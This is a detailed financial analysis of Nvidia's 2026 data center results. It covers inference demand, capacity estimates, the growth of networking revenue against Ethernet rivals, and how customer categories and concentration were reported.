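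InferenceX has AMD results for DeepSeek-R1. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, a million tokens cost about 65% less on the GB300 than on AMD's MI355X at two of three speeds, but 13% more at the fastest. In a similar SemiAnalysis comparison, the older GB200's tokens cost 8% to 43% less than the MI355X's. These figures depend on July 2026 prices and on estimates of what each chip costs a hyperscaler to own. They support Nvidia's claim to have the cheapest tokens at ordinary speeds, but not at every speed.

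### Reasoning and agents as a source of demand

Higher throughput could in principle reduce Nvidia's sales. If customers wanted a fixed number of tokens, they would need 64% fewer GPUs after a 2.77-fold gain. They bought more GPUs, so either their token use grew faster than efficiency or they expected it to.

Nvidia's explanation in May 2026 was that AI had moved from single answers to reasoning and then to agents. A simple chatbot reads a question and writes a reply. A reasoning model first writes a long series of intermediate steps, many of which the user never sees. An agent repeats this process many times, keeping a growing record of its work. For example, it may write code, run it, read the errors and try again. Huang said in August 2025 that this could take 100 or 1,000 times as much computing as a single answer.

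A single task can easily reach the lower figure. If a chatbot's reply takes 300 tokens and an agent writes 1,000 tokens at each of 60 steps, the agent produces 200 times as many, not counting the tokens it reads. Huang's figure compares two kinds of task but doesn't measure how common each has become. Many requests are still short, so total demand did not necessarily grow 100-fold.

The mix appears to have shifted toward inference. On the November 2025 call, Jim Schneider of Goldman Sachs recalled that Nvidia had once tied about 40% of its shipments to inference. A few months later, Nvidia described inference as the dominant workload in its annual report. Kress also cited the AI developers' own numbers. Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $7 billion by October 2025, up from $1 billion at the start of the year, and OpenAI had 800 million weekly users and a million business customers.

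Anthropic's sevenfold growth was much faster than Nvidia's. But $7 billion a year is about 14% of what Nvidia's data center business sold in the October 2025 quarter alone. AI product revenue at that level could not have paid for the hardware. Most of the money had to come from investors, lenders or large technology companies spending their existing profits, all of whom were betting on later growth.

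Nvidia also attributed demand to the largest internet companies moving their search, advertising and recommendation systems from CPUs to GPUs. It expects this shift to make up about half of its long-term opportunity. Huang said in November 2025 that Meta had reported over 5% more ad conversions on Instagram thanks to a new model for choosing ads. Gains like this pay for the GPUs through businesses that already earn large profits, without relying on sales of AI subscriptions. Nvidia does not publish how much of the $75.2 billion came from such work.

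The best evidence of a shortage is the rising price of renting old GPUs. Kress said in February 2026 that Hopper and much of the six-year-old Ampere generation were sold out in the cloud. In May she said that rents had risen since the start of the year by 20% for the H100 and nearly 15% for the A100, an Ampere processor. GPUs can be sold out because customers have reserved ones they barely use. Rising rents are stronger evidence, because rents for old processors would normally fall as much faster ones arrive. Nvidia does have an interest in reporting high rents, which help its customers borrow against their GPUs. The scarcity might also partly reflect slow construction of data centers, with new GPUs waiting for power while customers compete for the old ones. Still, a 20% rise in rents would be very surprising if the Blackwell systems sold over the previous year had met demand.

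### How much capacity $75.2 billion bought

Power is the usual measure of AI capacity because it often limits what a data center can hold. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Huang said in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion, with about $35 billion going to Nvidia. In November he put Nvidia's share at about $30 billion for Grace Blackwell and $20 billion to $25 billion for Hopper.

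Revenue of $75.2 billion corresponds to 2.5 gigawatts at $30 billion per gigawatt, or 2.1 gigawatts at $35 billion. Vivek Arya of Bank of America had heard estimates from $25 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt, which would give 3.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

Another Nvidia statement implies a higher number. Kress said in February 2026 that customers had deployed nearly nine gigawatts of Blackwell infrastructure. Nvidia's data center revenue for the fiscal year to January 2026 was $194 billion, including Hopper. Even if all of that revenue had come from Blackwell systems already running, it would amount to only about $22 billion per gigawatt. The first Blackwell sales, late in the previous fiscal year, were too small to close the gap. At that rate, the April 2026 quarter's sales equal about 3.5 gigawatts.

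An estimate based on rack production falls in between. A thousand racks a week is 13,000 in a quarter. Compute revenue without Hopper was about $41 billion in the October 2025 quarter, or $3.2 million per rack if every Blackwell GPU had gone into one. At that price, $60.4 billion would buy about 19,000 racks, which would contain 1.4 million GPUs and draw 2.6 gigawatts. Cooling and other equipment would bring the total to around 3 gigawatts. The estimate's weak point is the production rate, which Kress expected to rise during the October quarter. If it did, revenue per rack was lower and the number of racks was higher. Nvidia also sold many Blackwell GPUs outside these racks.

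A fair estimate is therefore 2 to 3.5 gigawatts, or roughly 0.9 million to 1.5 million GPUs. The upper half seems more likely, since the checks based on deployments and production both support it. Huang's figure of $30 billion to $35 billion may be for a site with more Nvidia networking than the average customer buys.

Revenue is also an imperfect guide to growth in capacity. Nvidia earns more per gigawatt from Blackwell than it did from Hopper, so the power its products need probably grew by less than 92% over the year, while their computing capacity grew by more. Converting the estimate into tokens adds far more uncertainty. At the speeds SemiAnalysis tested, a million GB300 GPUs could produce from 1 billion to 12 billion tokens a second on DeepSeek-R1, depending on how fast each user wants an answer.

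## Networking in the April 2026 quarter

Networking grew much faster than compute. Its revenue in the April 2026 quarter was $14.8 billion, up 199% from a year earlier and 35% from the previous quarter. Those growth rates imply networking revenue of about $4.95 billion in the April 2025 quarter and about $11.0 billion in the January 2026 quarter. Networking's share of data center revenue therefore rose from about 12.7% to 19.7% over the year. Networking accounted for about $9.85 billion, or 27%, of the $36.1 billion year-over-year increase in data center revenue, and about 30% of the increase from the previous quarter.

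Some of the rise in networking's share came from the loss of H20 sales. If all H20 revenue was compute, networking was already 14.3% of the remaining data center revenue in the April 2025 quarter and accounted for 24% of the growth since then. The rest of the rise came from customers buying more networking relative to compute. They bought 14.5 cents of Nvidia networking for each dollar of compute in the April 2025 quarter and 24.5 cents a year later.

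The amounts marked "about" below follow from Nvidia's growth rates.

| Quarter | Networking revenue | Change from previous quarter | Share of data center revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | about $4.95 billion | | 13% |
| July 2025 | $7.3 billion | 46% | 18% |
| October 2025 | $8.2 billion | about 12% | 16% |
| January 2026 | about $11.0 billion | 34% | 18% |
| April 2026 | $14.8 billion | 35% | 20% |
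| July 2026 | about $17.5 billion | 18% | 20% |

### Links inside the rack, between racks and between sites

NVLink lets each of the 72 GPUs in a GB300 rack send 900 gigabytes a second while receiving data at the same rate, for a total of about 130 terabytes a second across the rack. It carries tokens to and from experts, as well as the partial results that GPUs must combine when they share a calculation. A GPU cannot start the next layer of the model until this data arrives. If it spends as much time waiting as calculating, its owner pays the same price for half the work.

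InfiniBand and Spectrum-X connect racks within a building. InfiniBand is a specialised network for supercomputers, and Spectrum-X is Nvidia's version of Ethernet, the standard that most data centers and offices use. With the current generation of either, a GB300 GPU can send up to 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) a second to other racks, a ninth of what it can send over NVLink.

Most of the heavy traffic between racks comes from training. Groups of GPUs work on different pieces of text, and each group calculates how the model's parameters should change. The groups must average these corrections before the next step. If each GPU holds corrections for 10 billion parameters at two bytes each, it has 20 gigabytes to average. With the usual method, it sends about twice that amount, which takes 0.4 seconds at the full speed of 800 gigabits a second. If the calculation takes two seconds and none of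 the sending overlaps with it, the GPUs are busy 83% of the time. On the previous generation of links, which run at 400 gigabits a second, the sending takes 0.8 seconds and the GPUs are busy 71% of the time.

The faster network therefore gets 17% more training out of the same GPUs. On $60.4 billion of compute, that gain would be worth about $10 billion, so a buyer can rationally spend a lot on links. The gain is usually smaller in practice because real software sends much of the data while the GPUs are calculating. Network speed still matters, and *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) lists network bandwidth with memory, power and cooling among the things that increasingly determine how much a large installation produces.

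Inference uses these links too. Some services process a prompt on one set of GPUs and generate the answer on another, so they must move the stored conversation between the two. A slow network then delays the first word of the reply.

An InfiniBand sender transmits only when the next switch has signalled free space, so switches do not have to drop packets under load. Ordinary Ethernet, which was developed for many small, unrelated flows, typically sends each flow along one fixed path and drops packets when a switch runs out of buffer space. During AI training, thousands of GPUs send very large flows at the same time. Two of those flows can share one path while another is unused, and every GPU then waits for the slowest transfer.

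Spectrum-X spreads the packets of a flow over all the free paths, and Nvidia's adapters put the data back in order on arrival. Nvidia said in 2024 that xAI's Colossus cluster reached 95% of the network's maximum throughput this way, against 60% for standard Ethernet. In the training example, a drop to 60% would cut GPU use from 83% to 75%. However, the comparison with standard Ethernet is Nvidia's own, and rival Ethernet makers have since added similar techniques.

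Distance is the main difficulty for links between sites. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel each kilometre of fibre, so a signal takes a millisecond to reach a site 100 kilometres away and return. In that time, one 800-gigabit link sends 100 megabytes before the sender can learn that the far end is congested. In August 2025, Nvidia announced Spectrum-XGS, a version of its Ethernet for such distances that adjusts congestion control to the length of the link.

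Bandwidth between sites depends on how much fibre the operator has. Operators are unlikely to give every GPU its own fast connection to another city, so software has to keep the constant exchanges within each site and send only occasional updates, training data and saved copies of models between sites. If an update is late, the other site either waits or continues with slightly outdated parameters. Slow links between sites hardly affect inference, because each site can answer requests alone. On the May 2026 call, Nvidia's Kress said that Google's A5X service could support up to 960,000 GPUs of the coming Rubin generation across multiple sites.

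### Why networking outgrew compute

The NVL72 rack made NVLink a much bigger product. Hopper servers had their NVLink switches on the same board as the GPUs, but each rack comes with separate switch trays and more than 5,000 copper cables. VectorShift's *2026 q3 summary* attributes networking's 162% growth in the October 2025 quarter to the start of NVLink sales at this scale and to double-digit growth in both Spectrum-X and InfiniBand. As racks became a larger part of Nvidia's sales, networking revenue rose without customers deciding separately to buy a network.

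Larger clusters also need more switching for each GPU. Nvidia's current InfiniBand switch has 144 ports. In a network with two levels of switches, each lower switch uses half its ports for GPUs and half for the level above, which allows at most 144 × 72, or 10,368, GPUs at full speed. Each GPU's connection then uses three switch ports. A bigger cluster needs a third level, which raises this to five ports per GPU, or 67% more. Operators can avoid some of the extra ports by accepting less bandwidth at the top level or by building several parallel networks. But Kress said in May 2026 that Microsoft's Fairwater data center ran on hundreds of thousands of Blackwell GPUs, far beyond the two-level limit. The number of partner data centers above 10 megawatts had nearly doubled in a year, to more than 80.

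XDR, the new generation of InfiniBand, arrived at the same time and runs at 800 gigabits per second per port, twice the speed of the previous generation. The adapters in the GB300 rack support that full speed, while those in the GB200 rack are limited to 400 gigabits per second. Kress said InfiniBand revenue had more than quadrupled from a year earlier because of XDR. Some of that growth may reflect weak sales in early 2025, if buyers were delaying orders until the faster equipment came out.

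The shift seems to have ended by the summer. In August 2026 Nvidia reported that networking revenue had grown 18% from the previous quarter, to about $17.5 billion, the same rate as data center revenue overall. Customers were still spending a little over 24 cents on networking for every dollar they spent on compute. One would expect a steady ratio once racks make up most sales and new clusters resemble the previous ones.

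Nvidia's headline results for the October 2026 quarter give $107.6 billion in data center revenue but don't list networking separately. At the July quarter's share, networking revenue would have been about $21 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) gives $106 billion for "Compute & Networking", but that is the accounting segment, not networking revenue.

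### What comes with the rack and what a buyer can choose

Nvidia is the only supplier of the NVLink switches in its GB300 NVL72 rack. Its NVLink Fusion programme lets some other companies connect their own chips to NVLink, but not supply the rack's switches. Nvidia extended the programme to the chip designer Marvell during the April quarter.

Buyers can connect racks with InfiniBand or Ethernet. InfiniBand in practice means buying from Nvidia, which acquired the main supplier, Mellanox, in 2020. With Ethernet, buyers can choose Nvidia's Spectrum-X or order switches from Arista, Cisco or a contract manufacturer. The largest buyers can even use their own adapters inside the rack, as Amazon has long done. Kress said Amazon's cloud was collaborating with Nvidia on Spectrum networking, which suggests Nvidia is working with a customer that had mostly done without its network.

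Nvidia does not publish separate revenue figures for NVLink, InfiniBand and Spectrum-X, or how much of a rack's price it assigns to networking. Two statements by Kress allow a rough estimate for Spectrum-X. In August 2025 she said its revenue was running at more than $10 billion a year, and in August 2026 she said it had grown to 2.6 times the level of a year earlier. If the first figure meant $10 billion to $12 billion, Spectrum-X brought in $6.5 billion to $7.8 billion in the July 2026 quarter. If it grew at the same rate as the rest of networking between the April and July quarters, it brought in $5.5 billion to $6.6 billion in the April quarter.

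That would be around two-fifths of networking revenue, leaving $8 billion to $9 billion for NVLink, InfiniBand and everything else. Since InfiniBand revenue more than quadrupled while total networking revenue tripled, the rest of networking must have grown less than threefold.

Networking revenue can raise Nvidia's sales without anyone installing more GPUs. NVLink revenue is part of the price of the machine, and additional Spectrum-X revenue can come from money the same customer would otherwise have paid to Arista. If networking had grown only as fast as compute, data center revenue would have risen 77% rather than 92%. Compute growth, or the roughly 105% figure excluding the H20, is therefore a better guide than total data center growth to how many more processors customers wanted.

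### Is Spectrum-X larger than its Ethernet rivals combined?

Kress said on the May 2026 call that Spectrum-X was now "larger than all Ethernet network peers combined". She did not say which companies she counted as peers or which of their products she included.

In the first quarter of 2026, Nvidia ranked first in data center Ethernet switch revenue for the first time, according to the research firm IDC, as reported in *Nvidia GPU-network ecosystem tops data center Ethernet switches* (Liang, 2026). Arista, Cisco, Huawei and HPE were among the companies behind it. *NVIDIA Quietly Claims Top Spot In The Datacenter Ethernet Switching Market* (Mujtaba, 2026) puts the whole market at a record $15.4 billion that quarter.

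Nvidia was the largest seller of data center Ethernet, but it almost certainly did not outsell all the others combined. To do so, it would have needed more than $7.7 billion of that market, which is over half of its networking revenue for the April quarter. Spectrum-X revenue was at most $6.6 billion by the estimate above. That figure also includes adapters and other parts that are not switches, so Nvidia's share of the switch market was probably well under 43%. IDC's quarter ended in March and Nvidia's in late April, but a few weeks of growth would not easily close the gap.

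Its claim looks stronger against individual companies. Arista is the clearest comparison because it sells finished Ethernet switches, many of them to the same cloud companies. aktiencheck.de's *Arista Networks Quartalszahlen* (2026) gives Arista's revenue for the September 2026 quarter as $3.66 billion and its forecast for the year as just over $13.3 billion. Working back from these figures and the fourth-quarter forecast gives about $2.7 billion for January to March. Spectrum-X revenue was at least twice that, even though Arista's figure includes service contracts and equipment for office networks. Sci-Tech Today's *Arista Networks Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026) puts Arista's services revenue at $468 million in the September quarter.

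Broadcom and Cisco are harder to compare with Nvidia. Broadcom mainly sells the chip inside the switch, which *AI Cluster Networking, Explained* (Sean, 2026) distinguishes from the finished chassis around it. Adding Broadcom's chip sales to the sales of companies that build switches around them would count the same chips twice. Comparing Broadcom's chips with Nvidia's complete systems would favor Nvidia, because a finished switch sells for much more than its chip. Cisco's company-wide sales would make it look like a larger competitor than it is, because they include routers, security software and office networks, none of which competes with Spectrum-X.

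Perhaps Kress meant only Ethernet for connecting AI processors. Arista expects about $7 billion from AI networking in 2027, or $1.75 billion a quarter, and Spectrum-X was already more than three times that size in April 2026. By that narrow definition, Nvidia could be larger than Arista and Cisco together. Kress's comparison is more doubtful if it includes equipment that cloud companies design around Broadcom chips and have manufacturers such as Celestica build. That equipment has no single brand, so it is easy to leave out of a list of peers.

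### The case for open Ethernet

The argument against buying the network from Nvidia is mostly about bargaining power. With standard Ethernet, a cloud company can take bids from several switch makers, replace one later and connect processors from different suppliers to one network. Arista's chief executive, Jayshree Ullal, expects AI data centers with more than 10 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2027, using processors from more than ten suppliers. Arista has presented open rack designs with AMD, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft and others. Its management says cloud companies are moving from proprietary links to open Ethernet, according to finanzen.at's *Arista Networks* (2026).

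Open Ethernet is less open at the chip level, since many competing switches use Broadcom silicon. Sean argues that the switch chip remains the constraint on supply. Open Ethernet is also not necessarily inexpensive. Arista's adjusted gross margin in the September quarter was 64%, lower than Nvidia's 75% but far above what a maker of generic equipment could earn.

Nvidia replies that Spectrum-X is Ethernet. In November 2025 Kress said that Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and xAI were building very large data centers with Spectrum-X switches and that each would run the network operating system of its choice. In May 2026 Huang argued more broadly that Nvidia designs all the parts of its platform to work together, then sells them separately so that customers can buy the ones they want.

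A customer can connect other companies' equipment to a Spectrum-X switch. But the system relies on Nvidia's switches and adapters working together to spread packets and reorder them, so a customer who replaces either may lose performance.

Buyers have so far accepted that price. Spectrum-X revenue grew 160% in the year to the July 2026 quarter, while Arista's total revenue grew 58.5% in the year to September. Nvidia is taking share. In July 2026 it moved to defend its position at the top of the market with a new switch, Spectrum-6. *Nvidia pushes Spectrum-6 Ethernet into gigascale AI factories* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the switch as a bid for the networks of the world's largest AI data centers.

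UALink, the open alternative to NVLink inside the rack, has had a harder time. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others started it in May 2024 as a shared standard for connecting up to 1,024 processors. Tom's Hardware's *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches* (2026) reports that Marvell has stopped developing switches made specifically for UALink because its main customers chose Ethernet. Matt Murphy, Marvell's chief executive, said there was "no longer a market" for such switches. Marvell will still support the UALink protocol over Ethernet, an arrangement AMD used when it showed its MI455X platform earlier in 2026.

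The end of Marvell's switch removes one rival to NVLink but strengthens another, Ethernet. If Ethernet can do the work inside the rack, makers of other processors can use switches from a much larger industry instead of creating their own. AMD, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia itself support ESUN, a project to standardise Ethernet for this purpose. Nvidia can support it without giving up NVLink revenue, since a buyer of its racks still gets NVLink. It would lose that revenue if a customer chose another company's processors, because the networking built into the rack is sold with the processors.

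## Who bought the systems in the April 2026 quarter

In May 2026, Nvidia reported that data center revenue for the April quarter was split almost evenly between Hyperscale customers, at $37.9 billion, and ACIE, its category for everyone else, at $37.4 billion. In August, Nvidia moved one large company from ACIE to Hyperscale, which changed the April quarter's figures to $43.1 billion for Hyperscale and $32.2 billion for ACIE.

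### The split Nvidia reported in May

In the May version, Hyperscale revenue rose 12% from the January quarter and 115% from a year earlier, while ACIE revenue rose 31% and 74% over the same periods. ACIE accounted for $8.9 billion (69%) of the $12.9 billion increase in data center revenue from the January quarter, but only $15.9 billion (44%) of the $36.1 billion increase from a year earlier.

The two periods show such different results because ACIE revenue was weak in mid-2025. It fell from $21.5 billion in the April 2025 quarter to $17.2 billion in the July quarter, according to a table Nvidia published with the new categories. It did not pass its April level until the January 2026 quarter, while hyperscale revenue grew throughout.

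Even in the May version, ACIE's share of data center revenue fell over the year, from 55% to just under 50%. Commentators still took the near-even split as a sign of a widening customer base. CIO Dive wrote that Nvidia's earnings were "not fully concentrated in hyperscalers", and Futurum's *NVIDIA Q1 FY2027* called ACIE more than a reporting change.

### The August revision

In its filing for the July quarter, Nvidia (2026) said it had moved a company from ACIE to Hyperscale "due to a change in their business model" and had reclassified past revenue from that company to match. Comparing the figures reported in August with those reported in May therefore gives the wrong growth rates. Hyperscale revenue of $48.7 billion in the July quarter was 29% above the original April figure but only 13% above the revised one. ACIE revenue of $40.3 billion was 8% above the original April figure and 25%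 above the revised one.

Because only one company moved, the difference between the May table and the Nvidia table from August equals that company's purchases.

| Revenue, $ billion | April 2025 quarter | January 2026 quarter | April 2026 quarter | Change on the quarter | Change on the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale, May version | 17.6 | 33.8 | 37.9 | 12% | 115% |
| Hyperscale, August version | 22.3 | 42.2 | 43.1 | 2% | 93% |
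| ACIE, May version | 21.5 | 28.5 | 37.4 | 31% | 74% |
| ACIE, August version | 16.9 | 20.1 | 32.2 | 60% | 91% |
| The company that moved | 4.7 | 8.4 | 5.2 | −38% | 11% |
| Data center total | 39.1 | 62.3 | 75.2 | 21% | 92% |

In the August version, Hyperscale had 57% of data center revenue in the April 2026 quarter and ACIE had 43%, instead of the even split reported in May. The revision also raises ACIE's share of that quarter's growth to 94%, or $12.1 billion of the $12.9 billion increase. The share rose because the company that moved from ACIE to Hyperscale had cut its purchases by $3.2 billion that quarter, and the cut now reduces Hyperscale's growth instead of ACIE's.

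The revision only changed how purchases were classified. The May version is still the better guide to demand from the established hyperscalers because it leaves out the newcomer, while the August version is better for judging demand from everyone else.

Nvidia's customer base may not have widened over the year. ACIE's revised share of data center revenue was 43% in both the April 2025 and April 2026 quarters. It had fallen to 31% in the October 2025 quarter, so most of the jump in early 2026 was a return to its earlier level. The loss of H20 sales to China makes the two April quarters harder to compare, because Nvidia does not say which category its Chinese customers were in. If all $4.6 billion of H20 revenue in the April 2025 quarter was in ACIE, then ACIE's share of the remaining business rose from 36% to 43%. If it was all in Hyperscale, ACIE's share fell from 49% to 43%. The second case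 is possible because buyers such as Alibaba and Tencent are very large consumer internet companies.

In February 2026 Kress said that hyperscalers accounted for just over half of data center revenue in the January quarter, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, but Nvidia's revised figure is 68%. On the August call she said that customers other than hyperscalers "will represent roughly half" of the data center business. *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from customers beyond hyperscalers* (Estrada, 2026) describes this as already true, but ACIE's share in the July quarter was 45%. Growth rates that Tom's Hardware gives for the October quarter match the August version of the split, so Nvidia does not seem to have revised it again.

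### Which company moved

Nvidia did not name the company. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management believes it is SpaceX, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Rises Overnight*. SpaceX acquired xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, which had built the Colossus data centers in Memphis for its own Grok models. SpaceX has since begun renting capacity to rival developers. Leong (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Wins Exclusive SpaceX Pact For Space-Based AI Servers* that SpaceX's AI revenue rose 213% to $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, helped by cloud hosting agreements.

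The purchases are also uneven, which makes them look like those of a company that builds a few enormous sites. They rose from $0.2 billion in the April 2024 quarter to $2.8 billion in the next. They dropped below $0.3 billion in the July 2025 quarter, then reached $8.4 billion two quarters later. A cloud company with dozens of sites would probably buy more evenly.

SpaceX is still the most likely candidate, though some of the numbers fit less well. Munster put SpaceX at about 3% of Nvidia's total revenue in the April quarter, while the revision implies 6.3%. The company that moved bought $18.1 billion of Nvidia products in the four quarters to January 2026. SpaceX's capital spending in 2025, including rockets and satellites, was $20.7 billion, of which more than half went to AI, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*. If SpaceX was that company, it had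 very little left for rockets, unless xAI leased many of its machines instead of buying them.

If it is SpaceX, the move is hard to reconcile with Huang's explanation that AI clouds belong in ACIE because they do not design chips. A company that starts renting out Nvidia hardware becomes more like CoreWeave than Google, and Musk has said that SpaceX will use only Nvidia chips in its AI data centers. Munster justified the move by SpaceX's size, since the company expects 8 gigawatts of capacity to come online in 2027. Sidharth Sogani, chief executive of Blue Aster Capital, similarly said in Mint's *SpaceX’s Nvidia tie-up signals AI spending is moving beyond hyperscalers* that the definition of a hyperscaler was "quietly expanding". If size is the test, a large AI cloud could move next, and ACIE's historical figures would change again.

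### The three largest direct customers

Nvidia reports customer concentration by who places the order, not by who operates the data center. It disclosed that three direct customers accounted for 21%, 17% and 16% of total revenue in the April 2026 quarter, or about $44 billion together. A year earlier it disclosed only two, at 16% and 14%, or about $13 billion together.

Revenue from all other direct customers grew just 22%, from about $31 billion to about $38 billion. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap between them and the three largest customers. Companies generally disclose only customers that reach 10% of revenue, so the April 2025 figure for other customers could include up to $4.4 billion from the third-largest buyer. Even so, the three largest direct customers accounted for roughly 70% or more of the growth in Nvidia's total revenue.

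The three companies that buy more than half of Nvidia's products do not necessarily use them all. One of the three may be a server maker that supplies a dozen clouds, banks and laboratories, in which case Nvidia reports one very large customer where there are many users. A cloud company that spreads its orders over four server makers could also use 15% of Nvidia's output without appearing among the large direct customers.

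All three customers must have had their headquarters in the United States, at least as Nvidia classifies them. The filing shows that customers headquartered in Taiwan bought $12.0 billion in total, less than the smallest of the three did alone, and customers in China and the rest of the world bought even less. The three also cannot all have been established hyperscalers buying for themselves, because their $44 billion is more than the $37.9 billion that Nvidia attributed to that whole group in May. The company that moved was too small to be one of them. At least one of the three was probably an American server maker or distributor. Dell and Super Micro are obvious candidates, though Nvidia names neither.

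These shares can change quickly. In the July quarter, only one direct customer was above 10%, at 16%. It cannot have been April's largest customer, because that company's share of half-year revenue would then have been about 18%, and the highest Nvidia reports is 16%. So April's largest customer cut its purchases from about $17 billion to less than $10 billion while data center revenue grew 18%. Between the two quarters, revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan rose from $12.0 billion to $27.0 billion, while revenue from those headquartered in the US fell from $63.8 billion to $60.1 billion. This is probably because some cloud companies began to order through Taiwanese manufacturers, not because US demand fell.

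Nvidia discloses much less about concentration among its indirect customers than among its direct ones, although the indirect figures would matter more to an investor. It estimates indirect customers' purchases from order information, product specifications, internal sales data and other sources, and says that some of these customers each account for 10% or more of its revenue. It does not disclose how many there are or their exact shares.

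Nvidia also estimates that "one AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from its customers. The company is very probably OpenAI, which uses that phrase to describe itself. A "meaningful" amount could be 5% of revenue or 20%.

### The hyperscalers' budgets

By late February 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta expected to spend almost $700 billion on AI data centers during the year, SiliconANGLE reported. That averages about $175 billion a quarter, and Nvidia's $37.9 billion from established hyperscalers equals about 22% of it. Nvidia's actual share of the four companies' spending could be lower, because its Hyperscale category includes other customers, or higher, because spending was rising through the year and was probably below average in the early months. The rest of the spending goes to buildings, power equipment,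 ordinary servers, other suppliers' parts and the companies' own chips.

In May, Kress said analysts expected hyperscalers' capital spending to exceed $1 trillion in 2027. Huang then told the same audience that hyperscalers were already at $1 trillion "this year", which looks like a slip given the forecast Kress had just cited. On the August call, Kress put capital spending by the five largest hyperscalers at nearly $800 billion for 2026 and $1.3 trillion for 2027.

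Huang also said in May that Nvidia was gaining share among the hyperscalers. The analyst Ben Reitzes expected their capital spending to grow 90% to 100% in 2026. Nvidia's sales to the established hyperscalers had grown faster than that, by 115% over the year, which supports Huang's claim. Their 12% growth in the latest quarter supports it less, since that rate comes to only 57% a year. A few large deliveries or a shortage of supply could explain the difference, so one quarter is weak evidence either way.

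Individual orders are very large. Kress said in May that Amazon's cloud would add more than 1 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, starting in 2026. Nvidia probably sold about that many GPUs to all its customers in the April quarter. In August Amazon added 2 million more, for delivery by July 2028.

Nvidia does not separate the GPUs that hyperscalers buy for their own products from the GPUs they rent to others, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this spending depends on AI developers that are still raising money.

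### AI clouds, other businesses and governments

Nvidia did not disclose its AI cloud revenue, which had more than tripled over the year, but the revised ACIE figures put an upper limit on it. ACIE revenue grew by $15.3 billion, so if sales to its other customers did not shrink, AI clouds added at most that much. Tripling by adding $15.3 billion would bring AI cloud revenue to $23 billion. But if ACIE lost all the H20 sales during the year, AI clouds could have made up for that loss as well, which raises the limit to about $30 billion.

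Nvidia's forecast of AI cloud capacity suggests that AI clouds are not far below that ceiling. On the August call, Nvidia said it expects them to have 8 gigawatts installed at the end of 2026, up from about 3 gigawatts a year earlier. Kress put Nvidia's revenue opportunity at $25 billion per gigawatt for Blackwell. At that rate, the 5 gigawatts added in 2026 would bring in $125 billion over the year, or about $31 billion in an average quarter. The April quarter was probably below average, and not every cloud buys everything from Nvidia. Still, AI clouds very likely accounted for more than half of ACIE's $32.2 billion.

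Ordinary businesses that install their own machines were a much smaller group. In the year to July 2026, carmakers and other automotive companies bought $8 billion of equipment for their own sites, and financial services, manufacturing and health care together bought $7 billion. That $15 billion is about 14% of ACIE's revenue over those twelve months. Kress's examples included the trading firms Jane Street and Hudson River Trading and the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb. The total leaves out other industries and the many companies that rent from clouds instead of buying, but most of Huang's 250,000 potential customers were still prospects.

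Revenue from governments and the national projects they back, which Nvidia calls sovereign revenue, was more than 80% higher in the April 2026 quarter than a year earlier. Total data center revenue grew 92%, so the governments' share probably slipped. In the July quarter, sovereign revenue grew another 35% from the previous quarter, to more than three times its level a year earlier. These figures imply that it fell by roughly a fifth between the April and July quarters of 2025. Sales can easily vary this much when they depend on a few national projects.

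Much of this government demand is also AI cloud demand. Kress said in August that Nvidia's sovereign business came primarily through regional AI clouds, such as Yotta in India and Firebird in Armenia. She said this was because a country will give land and power to a local company more readily than to a foreign hyperscaler. Adding sovereign revenue to AI cloud revenue would therefore count many of the same sales twice.

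ACIE includes some demand from the hyperscalers. In its July filing, Nvidia lists "hyperscalers utilizing AI clouds" among the sources of ACIE's growth, and Kress said that they buy this capacity to supplement what they build themselves. If Microsoft rents GPUs from an AI cloud, Nvidia counts the sale of those GPUs as ACIE revenue, although Microsoft is paying to use them. Nvidia does not say how much of ACIE comes from such arrangements, but they make 43% an upper limit on the share of April's data center demand that was independent of the largest technology companies, at least among the machines that Nvidia can sort into its categories.

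### OpenAI and Anthropic as tenants

OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their computing from systems owned by other companies, which are spread across both of Nvidia's categories. Anthropic's suppliers include two hyperscalers, Amazon and Microsoft, and an AI cloud, CoreWeave. SpaceX is also a supplier, and if Munster is right, Nvidia counted it in ACIE in May and in Hyperscale by August.

An AI developer that needs 100,000 GPUs might rent 50,000 from Amazon, which orders the racks from a manufacturer in Taiwan. It might rent another 30,000 from CoreWeave and 20,000 from a government-backed cloud in Europe, both of which buy from the same American server maker. Nvidia would record 50,000 GPUs under Hyperscale and 50,000 under ACIE, with some of the ACIE sales also counted as sovereign revenue. Its geographic table would show half the sales in Taiwan and half in the United States, and its list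 of direct customers would contain the two manufacturers. The developer would not appear in any of these breakdowns, although all the sales depend on its demand.

Nvidia counts each GPU once, so this does not inflate revenue, but it makes the customer base look more diverse than it is. If the developer ran short of money, orders from two clouds, a government project and two manufacturers could all fall together.

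Companies can also rent out GPUs they already own without generating a new sale for Nvidia. According to IDC (2026), Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and over 300 megawatts of capacity. The site was originally associated with xAI, and SpaceX has now made it available to Anthropic. Under the wider agreement for capacity at the Colossus sites, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to Futurum's *SpaceX S-1*. None of that $3.75 billion a quarter is Nvidia revenue, because Nvidia recorded the sale when the GPUs were first bought for Grok. Nvidia earns more only if SpaceX buys new machines, and those purchases would again be in SpaceX's name.

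Anthropic's demand probably explains little of the growth up to April 2026. Huang said in May that Nvidia's coverage of Anthropic had been "largely zero until just recently". Cloud providers may have bought some of the April quarter's systems with Anthropic in mind, but most of the capacity Huang described was still to come.

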